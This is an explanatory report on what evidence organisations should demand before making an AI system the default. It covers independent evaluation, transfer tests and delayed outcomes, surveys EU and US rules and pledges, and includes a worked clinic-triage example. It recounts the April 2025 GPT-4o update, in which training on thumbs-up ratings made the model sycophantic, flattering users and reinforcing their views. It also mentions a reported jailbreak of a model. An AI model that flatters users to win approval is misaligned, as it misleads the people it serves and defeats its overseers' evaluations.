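# Independent evaluation, transfer tests and delayed outcomes as conditions for making an AI system the default

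## What a release gate decides and why it asks for three kinds of evidence

A release gate is a point at which someone must present specified evidence before an AI system goes into wider use. Companies run gates when deciding whether to launch a new model. Hospitals, schools and government departments run them when deciding whether to give a purchased system to all their staff or students. They can approve the system, reject it or allow limited use. The most consequential gate comes before default use, in which people get the system unless they or someone acting for them turns it off. Before then, the system is a pilot or an option people must choose for themselves.

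The people who run a release gate can demand three kinds of evidence. An independent evaluation is done by a party that controls its own methods and conclusions, and that the developer does not own, govern or pay according to the result. A transfer test checks whether a result from one setting holds for other places, people, tasks or conditions of use. Follow-up of delayed outcomes measures effects that appear only weeks, months or years after use, such as whether students keep a skill. The reasons for demanding all three are clearest in the case of a developer that ran many checks, got good results and still had to withdraw its product within days.

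### What changes when a system becomes the default

When an AI system becomes the default, the number of people using it changes first. In *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools*, NHS England announced that it would extend Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software, from a trial of more than 30,000 workers to 505,000 staff. This is wider access, not default use in the strict sense, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a tool causes a serious error for one user in 50,000. A trial of 30,000 people would have a 55% chance of containing no such case, but about ten cases would occur among 505,000 people.

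Making a system the default also changes who uses it. Pilots usually attract volunteers, who tend to be keener. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) allows a rough check, because the department gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. It then asked licence holders to keep a diary of their use. Volunteers supplied 82% of the 300 usable diaries, which works out to a response from about 35% of the volunteers and only 18% of the randomly selected staff. Among those who responded, satisfaction did not differ between the two groups. This is mildly reassuring, but the views of the roughly four-fifths of the random group who did not respond are unknown, and those staff are probably closer to the people a default would reach.

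Defaults lead people to use things they would never have signed up for themselves. The best-known evidence comes from US pensions. *Social Care Insurance*, a review of what influences people to buy care cover, reports a study by Madrian and Shea of a firm that switched its retirement plan from opt-in to automatic enrolment. A year after joining the company, 86% of automatically enrolled employees were in the plan, against 49% of those who had to sign up, though both groups were free to choose otherwise. The size of such effects varies considerably between settings, so we can't assume the same 37-point difference for software. But because defaults can raise usage in this way, high usage after an AI system becomes the default is poor evidence that people want it.

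A default is also harder to reverse than a pilot. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of how apps push AI features on their users, describes how the sports app Strava added AI comments to people's activities with no way to turn them off. The note-taking app Notion put an AI summary field into every new database, and users had to delete it by hand. A volunteer who dislikes a pilot can stop using it, but someone who dislikes a default has to find the setting that turns it off, if there is one. The organisation may also find it hard to go back, as OpenAI did in 2025.

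### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model that users of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, got by default. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained what had happened in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes the checks it ran before a launch:

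- Offline evaluations, in which staff score the model on fixed datasets covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be.
- Spot checks, in which internal experts spend a long time talking to the model. Staff called these "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch. They dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and also covered answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For the most advanced models OpenAI added tests for cyberattack and bioweapon risks, and red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour.
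- Small A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

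Training was part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test then partly measured the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just trained the model to win, so a good result was much less informative than it looked.

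The company watched early usage for two days after the rollout. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began rolling back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised six changes. It would treat behaviour problems, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even where the only evidence was indirect or qualitative. It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who opted in, and it would give more weight to spot checks. It would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, build better tests of whether models follow its published principles of behaviour, and tell users about even subtle updates, including known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI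 had conceded that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. The six changes are sensible, but none of them brings in an outside evaluator or commits the company to following users for any stated period.

Restoring an earlier version did not fully solve the problem either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the restored version, from late March, was among those that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI did not release a less validating default, GPT-5, until August, and some users then complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend.

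### Three gaps between a good result and a good system

The GPT-4o case contains three separate mistakes of inference, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

One gap is between what a developer reports and what is true. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account within a week of the rollback. In it, the company said that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both statements could be accurate if the channel was separate from the formal tests, but someone who read only the company's account would not know there was anything to reconcile. Developers also choose which tests to run. Anthropic, a competitor, had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, so an outside evaluator free to choose its own tests could have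 used the idea.

The requirement for independent evaluation addresses this gap, but "independent" needs a definition. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that AI companies neither own nor govern their evaluators, and that evaluators keep editorial control. They also rule out other significant business between a company and its evaluator, and any payment that depends on the findings.

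A second gap is between where a model is tested and where people use it. OpenAI said people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Nobody could tell from good scores in mathematics and coding how the model would treat someone in the middle of a family quarrel. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, recommend asking what exactly someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They judge that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but does not support the claim that it can reason at graduate level in general.

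Users differ, just as tasks do. When OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused those signs, but it implies that an A/B test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users, far too few to shift an average rating. A transfer test has to deliberately include the people and tasks that the original test left out.

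The third gap is between early measures and the outcome that matters. Thumbs-up ratings arrive within seconds and return rates within days, but it may take months to see whether the advice was good for the person. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this gap in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that these participants rated its quality about 9%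 higher.

In that experiment, the early measure went up while something people have reason to care about went down. This is strong evidence against relying on user approval, but only suggestive evidence about lasting harm, because the researchers asked about intentions straight after the chat and could not show whether friendships suffered later. The Copilot pilot showed a milder version of the same gap. In that pilot, 72% of respondents were satisfied, but the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time they saved had raised productivity. The matching requirement is to follow up the delayed outcome itself, or at least a surrogate measure (an early result used in place of the late one) backed by good evidence that it predicts the delayed outcome.

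Meeting one requirement leaves the other two gaps open. If an outside firm had rerun OpenAI's offline evaluations in April 2025, it would probably have confirmed the good scores, because the scores were accurate and the problem was what the datasets left out. A firm free to design its own tests might have done better, given enough time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Under the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Neither period is long enough for delayed outcomes to appear. Alex Mallen of the safety research group Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make evaluation results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Outside evaluators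 face that difficulty as much as developers do.

OpenAI could instead have repeated its A/B test on many more kinds of user. The ratings might well have held up, since Cheng and colleagues found that the preference for sycophantic models persisted after they controlled for demographics and familiarity with AI, at least among Americans. The result would then have transferred to other users, but the test would still have measured the wrong thing. A six-month follow-up run by OpenAI would have solved the problem of measuring too early, but readers would still have relied on what the company chose to publish about people who had volunteered.

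A single scale of evidence can mislead. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a preprint on AI systems that score or judge people, ranks evidence in five levels: laboratory tests, historical validation, independent audit, monitored field trial, and certification with ongoing review. It includes a useful table of what each level leaves unknown. An audit, for example, does not show how a system behaves inside real institutions, and a field trial does not establish that results generalise across regions, time and communities. But a field trial run by the developer alone would rank one level above an independent audit, despite not being independent. People running a release gate do better to check separately for independent evaluation, transfer tests and delayed outcomes.

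### Why some use has to come before default use

Evaluators can examine a system and test it on new tasks and data before anyone uses it, but they cannot measure delayed outcomes, such as an effect at six months, until somebody has used the system for that long. Requiring proof of all delayed outcomes before any use would therefore permanently exclude every system, including beneficial ones. OpenAI drew a related lesson from its own case, writing that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that evaluations miss.

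The solution is to let a limited number of people use the system first, under conditions that make the outcome measurable and the harm containable. *The Evidence Ladder* recommends specifying who takes part in such a trial and for how long, how people can opt out, and what result would stop it. A gate can do this through provisional admission, which permits limited use but lapses unless further evidence arrives by a set date. Starting with limited use helps with measurement as well as safety, because once everyone has the system, there is no group without it to compare them with.

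Waiting has commercial drawbacks, but it also means that people who would benefit go without, and early users bear risks that nobody can yet fully describe to them. Fast release cycles also make long studies harder to apply. By May 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that pace, a six-month study of one version would end after two newer versions had replaced it. Whoever runs the gate would then have to judge how well findings about the old version apply to the new one. The April update, which OpenAI had expected users to find fairly subtle, suggests that small changes can matter a great deal.

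### Statistical terms in the evidence

In a randomized trial, researchers use chance to decide who gets the system. The two groups then differ at the start only by luck, so a later difference too large to be luck is an effect of the system. Random assignment differs from random sampling. The Department for Business and Trade sampled some of its licence holders at random, which helps show what typical staff think, but its evaluation was not a randomized trial because it did not compare randomly formed groups with and without Copilot.

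A confidence interval shows how much a result could vary by chance. In the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the sycophantic model raised people's belief that they were in the right by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.26. If researchers repeated such a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The interval does not account for a biased sample or a badly chosen measure.

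The remaining terms describe systems that sort cases into two kinds. The table gives invented counts for an AI system that reads 1,000 scans and flags the ones where it detects a disease.

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the scan | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| System does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Because only 100 people have the disease, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 72% to 88%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%.

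Positive predictive value depends on how common the disease is. At a clinic where 10 people in 1,000 have it, the same system with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 8 of them and 99 healthy people, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

Most such systems produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which a scan is flagged. A lower cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. If the system in the table gave only a flag or no flag, its AUROC would be 0.85 at both clinics, even though about half of its flags are correct at one clinic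 and about one in fourteen at the other.

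## Which laws, standards and pledges already ask for this evidence

As of December 2026, no law, standard or pledge for AI in general requires all three kinds of evidence before a system becomes the default. The European Union has the broadest binding rules, but it has postponed the most relevant ones to 2027 and 2028. The United States relies on rules for federal agencies, a growing set of state laws, and pledges from a few large companies. Medical-device law is older and stricter, and comes closest to requiring all three. Most of these rules bind developers, so a school or company that adopts a system usually has to ask for any missing evidence itself.

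### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first is stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The second is AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A general writing assistant for office staff usually belongs to neither group, so these duties wouldn't apply even if an employer switched it on for everyone.

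The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, moved that date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 as the start for AI in products. Lawmakers explained that the technical standards were late and governments had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

A vendor that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the start date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A company that launches an essay-marking system in November 2027 could still sell it to private schools in 2029, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption is hard to apply to software that changes often. A vendor whose product runs on a model like GPT-4o would soon have to decide whether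 a change was significant.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider (roughly, the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, part of its online guide to the Act, providers of most stand-alone systems do this check themselves. Only biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition, may need a notified body, an outside assessor authorised by a government. Even then, the provider can choose self-assessment if it has fully applied the official standards.

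The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the Act's three steps for self-assessment. The provider checks its own quality management system, technical documentation, and design and development process. So the company that profits if a hiring or essay-marking system passes also decides whether it passes. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these systems, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do it.

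For AI in products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's safety law, and the assessment also covers the AI requirements. If that law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by applying official standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

The Act does not require providers to show that a result from one place holds in another. The closest requirement is in Article 10, which requires test data to reflect the setting where people will use the system, including its geography, as far as the system's purpose makes this necessary. A provider can meet this requirement with well-chosen data, without running the system at a new site. Article 60 permits testing in real conditions before sale but does not require it. The 2026 amendment extended that permission to AI in products.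 Such a test may last six months and be extended once by another six, so a provider using this route could not measure 18-month effects before selling the system.

Providers must monitor how their systems perform after sale. Lawmakers have dropped a plan for a binding monitoring template, and the Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. Providers will therefore have a lot of freedom over what they measure, and many will probably rely on logs, complaints and incident reports.

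Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use self-driving cars to explain why such records are weak evidence of performance. US regulators collect reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, but a company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities to crash, and companies differ in how much they learn about each crash. The same problem would arise with software. If one AI tutor drew 40 serious complaints from 400,000 pupils and another drew 10 from 50,000, the second would have a quarter as many complaints but twice the rate. Neither the count nor the rate would show whether pupils remembered less a year later.

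General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fall under a separate part of the Act, and their developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The code's safety chapter, published in July 2025, commits developers who sign it to bring in qualified independent evaluators for the models with the greatest potential for harm, unless the model is similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. The code also calls for evaluations whose results hold outside the test, and for monitoring after release. NPR describes outside evaluation under the Act as recommended but not required, which is fair because signing is voluntary. The exception for a failed search could matter in practice, because Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside verification, told NPR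 that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide.

### Binding rules in the United States

US federal agencies have some of the most complete duties of any adopter to test and monitor AI, under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deployment, an agency must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world results and write an impact assessment that includes an independent review. After deployment, it must monitor the system's performance and harmful effects.

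The reviewer can work for the same agency, as long as they did not help develop the system. They would be independent of an outside vendor but may still face pressure from colleagues who want to use the system. Agencies can waive some of the practices, and the memorandum does not bind states, private hospitals or companies choosing tools for their own staff.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind the law, in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies can verify their claims. A large developer must disclose how far it involved outside evaluators, but it can comply without using any. The law mainly produces information for regulators and the public, which is also useful to someone running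 a release gate, but it leaves the decision to launch with the developer. SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York, through the RAISE Act, and in Illinois.

Illinois has gone further on independence with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Starting in 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit by a competent and financially independent third party. No such duty was in force when NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law mandated outside evaluation, but SB 315 had already been enacted. The audits cover catastrophic risks and are not tied to releases. If a developer updated its model as often as GPT-4o was updated, about five major updates could reach users between audits.

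### Pledges and voluntary vetting

*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reports that eight companies joined seven earlier signatories in pledging internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. The White House named biosecurity and cybersecurity among the main risks. OpenAI, one of the original seven, still launched the GPT-4o update without a test for sycophancy.

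In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the details. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish them. Without those details, outsiders couldn't tell whether the government was asking for independent evaluation, transfer tests or evidence of delayed outcomes.

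The government can already stop a release by other means. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) describes how the government used an export-control order in June 2026 to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe. Sexton, who writes for the think tank Third Way, uses the case to argue for mandatory vetting. The case is at least a good argument for publishing the criteria, because a company cannot prepare evidence to meet a standard it doesn't know.

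The most prominent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed on September 29, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
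- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord's text on the external layer, in which an outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully confirm that they are, even if the model was making its users more stubborn in family quarrels, if the developer had never set up a control for that. The Accord mentions neither transfer tests nor effects on users over time.

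It also has no legal weight, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, though Trump called it "morally binding". On December 3 the signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and none of these dates requires a company to hold back a model until they do. The White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which sounds broader than checking controls, but the actual scope will depend on the contracts.

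Federal policy may change again soon. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Trump's AI task force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, which puts the deadline in early February 2027. Scott Kupor, one of its vice chairs, has said the government will not simply take companies' word for their safety work. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance.

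### Licensed verifiers and the capture objection

Several legislatures are considering a new kind of evaluator, the independent verification organisation. A public body would license organisations that show expertise, independence and sound methods, and they would then check whether an AI system met set criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the American laws and bills. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, creates a licence but does not require developers to use a licensed organisation. Connecticut has started a pilot with up to five such organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. The FRONTIER AI Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six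 months.

Sexton found a gap in the federal bill, which would not require anyone to decide, before a model reached the public, whether it should be released. The bill would create regular inspections, which are valuable. A licensed organisation that discovered an imminent catastrophic risk would also have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model.

Kalkar and colleagues propose something closer to a precondition for use. Each finding would apply only to the version, users, setting and purpose that the evaluator examined. It would not carry over automatically to another workplace or population, so a hospital could not simply rely on a verdict from elsewhere. This would be the strongest transfer rule of any proposal here. A new version would also need a fresh review. Evaluators could conclude that they had too little evidence to judge, so that a company could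 not gain by withholding information. Some of the authors belong to evaluation organisations that could gain work from such a regime, but the case for the design doesn't depend on who does the evaluating.

In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier companies to be subject to mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The wait would apply to internal research, not public release, so it would provide little evidence about delayed outcomes among ordinary users. It would also be too short to detect an effect that takes six months to appear.

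Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. One reason to take the charge seriously is that a company worth more than a trillion dollars can pay for audits far more easily than a start-up can. Another is that evaluators and company staff often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter, as Kalkar and colleagues note.

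Kalkar and colleagues worry about a different kind of capture, in which developers decide what evaluators look for. They point to a draft bill Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The government would therefore not act on a default chatbot that leaves people less willing to apologise, or a marking tool that underrates pupils in one region.

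The capture objection is strongest against rules that small companies can't afford to follow, or tests that large companies write for themselves. It is weaker against outside testing that applies only to the largest developers, as in Illinois and the FRONTIER bill, because the incumbents then bear the cost. The narrow focus on catastrophe seems a more serious problem for anyone deciding whether to make an AI system the default in a school or hospital, since even an honest audit of catastrophic risks would leave most of their questions unanswered.

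### Medical devices

Regulators generally treat software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device. In the United States, the highest-risk devices go through premarket approval, the strictest route to market. The company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective, and cannot sell it until the agency approves it.

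FDA rules also push companies towards evidence of transfer. A company that relies on data from a single investigator must justify why those data are enough to show that the results are reproducible. If it relies only on foreign data, it must show that they apply to American patients and medical practice. The agency can also require further study after approval as a condition of selling the device.

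Even this route does not require the full set of evidence. FDA reviewers are independent and can refuse approval, but they mostly judge evidence from studies that the company designed and ran. There is no general minimum length for follow-up, which depends on the device and what the company claims it does. Most AI devices take an easier route, 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company can often do that with stored scans, without following patients over time.

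In the EU, all but the lowest-risk medical devices generally need assessment by a notified body, and manufacturers must plan for clinical follow-up after sale. The AI Act will add further requirements for these devices in August 2028.

### How the instruments compare

The table compares the main laws, standards and pledges with the three requirements. "Partly required" means that a rule has broad exceptions or sets a weaker requirement.

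| Instrument | Legal force in December 2026 | Independent evaluation | Transfer test | Delayed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Binding from December 2, 2027 | Absent, except for some biometric systems | Partly required: test data must fit the setting | Partly required: monitoring after sale |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Binding from August 2, 2028 | Partly required: depends on the product law | Partly required: test data must fit the setting | Partly required: monitoring after sale |
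| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Partly required: two exceptions | Partly required: results should hold outside the test | Partly required: monitoring after release |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Binds federal agencies only | Partly required: reviewer can be internal | Partly required: tests must reflect real use | Partly required: monitoring after deployment |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Enacted state laws | Absent: SB 53 asks only for disclosure | Absent | Absent |
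| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Required yearly, but not before each release | Absent | Absent |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill before Congress | Required every six months, if passed | Absent | Absent |
| White House Accord | None | Partly required: auditor checks controls | Absent | Absent |
| FDA premarket approval | Binding | Partly required: FDA reviews company evidence | Partly required: company must justify narrow data | Partly required: length of follow-up varies |

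Of the three kinds of evidence, lawmakers least often require follow-up of delayed outcomes before a system becomes the default. Outside medicine, each entry in the last column is either blank or a duty to monitor the system once people are using it. Lawmakers require transfer tests only slightly more often, since the rules mostly cover the choice of test data or give a general instruction to test realistically. Independent evaluation has attracted far more political support, but the new audit laws and pledges call for it at set intervals or apply it to a developer's controls, rather than making it a condition of launch.

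No instrument in the table fully requires all three kinds of evidence before an AI system becomes the default. FDA premarket approval comes closest, but it applies to a small share of AI products. By contrast, the vendor of a new essay-marking system in the EU in 2028 could do its own assessment, using test data it had chosen, and start monitoring only after schools had bought the system. A school authority that wanted an outside evaluation, a trial in its own schools and a check on pupils' skills a year later would have to set those conditions itself.

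## Writing the claim and the pass mark before testing

A clinic or school that sets its own conditions should write them down before it sees any results. If it waits, its staff can pick whichever outcome came out best or decide that a shortfall was small enough to ignore. Lin and colleagues recommend starting from the decision and working out what evidence it needs, because evaluators often start from whatever data they already have. The document needs a claim and a pass mark. The claim states what the system does, for whom and compared with what. The pass mark is the result the system must reach to be admitted.

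### Why permission belongs to a use

Approving a model once for every department to use as it likes is simpler but risky, because a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, cite a field experiment in which management consultants who used AI did better work on many tasks. But on one complex managerial task, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer than consultants without it. A general approval based on the good results would have covered the task where AI did damage. Konrad and colleagues therefore argue that permission should attach to a specific use. The same model might be acceptable for low-stakes drafting and unacceptable for diagnosing patients on its own.

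A hospital with forty uses for a model doesn't need to run forty large trials, which would be too expensive. A week of spot checks may be enough for a tool that drafts meeting notes, as long as the permission is limited to that use and nobody later treats it as approval for triage. Staff can also check the logs to see what share of real queries falls inside the approved use, which Konrad and colleagues propose as a routine measure.

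### A claim for an imaginary clinic assistant

Suppose a group of clinics runs a phone line on which nurses tell patients whether they need same-day care. The clinics want to replace it with an AI assistant, which would answer every patient who didn't ask for a nurse. Audits show that the nurse line misses 4% of urgent cases, so of every 100 patients who need same-day care, it tells four that they can wait. The clinics might write this claim:

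| Element | What the clinics write down |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Release 3.2, with a fixed underlying model, instructions, reference documents and settings; patients type freely and get replies in full sentences |
| Users | Adults who contact the clinics in English |
| Task | Telling patients whether they need same-day care |
| Comparator | The nurse line at its usual staffing, over the same weeks |
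| Primary outcome | Share of urgent cases in which the service tells the patient to wait |
| Largest tolerable loss | 1 percentage point more missed cases than the nurse line |
| Refusal | The 95% confidence interval for the difference reaches 1 point, or the assistant breaks the limit on needless appointments |

Small changes to the configuration can alter the result. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) includes cases in which a model chose the wrong letter on a multiple-choice question about urgency but gave free-text advice that two AI judges considered correct. A multiple-choice test could therefore fail an assistant whose written advice is fine. If the vendor swaps the underlying model halfway through the test, the clinics will have tested a mixture of two products.

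The clinics must also specify who decides which cases were urgent and what the advice meant. In the same study, a clinician reviewed 16 replies without seeing the AI judges' verdicts. Agreement was high, but in one case both judges read the reply as advising care within 24 to 48 hours, while the clinician thought it wrongly put off a recommendation that should have been urgent. The clinics could have two clinicians make these judgements without knowing which service gave the advice. They should also decide in advance how to count urgent patients who give up partway through the chat, and it is safer to count them as missed.

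Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, advise naming a single primary outcome and registering the plan publicly before collecting data. The choice of outcome can matter a lot. In *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), the AI gave 24.6% of one group of 248 patients a lower urgency than their label, but missed only 7.7% of critical cases. A vendor that could choose its primary outcome after seeing the results would probably advertise the 7.7%, which rests on one missed case out of about 13. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2% to 36%, so the AI could be far better or far worse than the nurse line.

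A single outcome is also easy to game. An assistant that told everybody to come in today would never miss an urgent case, but it would overload the clinics. The refusal rule therefore also limits needless appointments. The limit could be sending in 3 percentage points more of the non-urgent patients than the nurse line does. Requiring the assistant to pass both tests doesn't increase the risk of approving a bad system, though it does make a good one somewhat more likely to fail.

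### How much worse is tolerable

The clinics might accept slightly more missed cases because the assistant answers instantly, works at night and frees nurses for other patients. If it had no such advantages, they should require it to do better than the nurse line. A non-inferiority test checks whether something new is worse than what it replaces by more than a set margin, which is the largest tolerable loss. The clinics can't ask for proof that the two services are exactly equal, because that would take infinitely many patients.

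Choosing a margin means deciding how much harm to accept in return for the advantages. If the clinics see 10,000 urgent cases a year, the nurse line misses 400. A margin of 1 percentage point would allow up to 100 more misses, and a margin of 2 points up to 200. *Superiority and non-inferiority* recommends asking expert clinicians and patients for the smallest difference that would matter to them. Schumi and Wittes (2011), in *Through the looking glass*, describe a worse method that they say is common, in which investigators work out how big a trial they can afford and then find a justification for the margin that fits it.

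Precedent isn't much help either. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a median margin of 8 percentage points among trials that used an absolute difference. The median was 20% when measured against the comparator's rate. A vendor could call either margin typical, but an 8-point margin would let the assistant miss 12% of urgent cases, three times as many as the nurses, while a 20% margin would allow only 4.8%.

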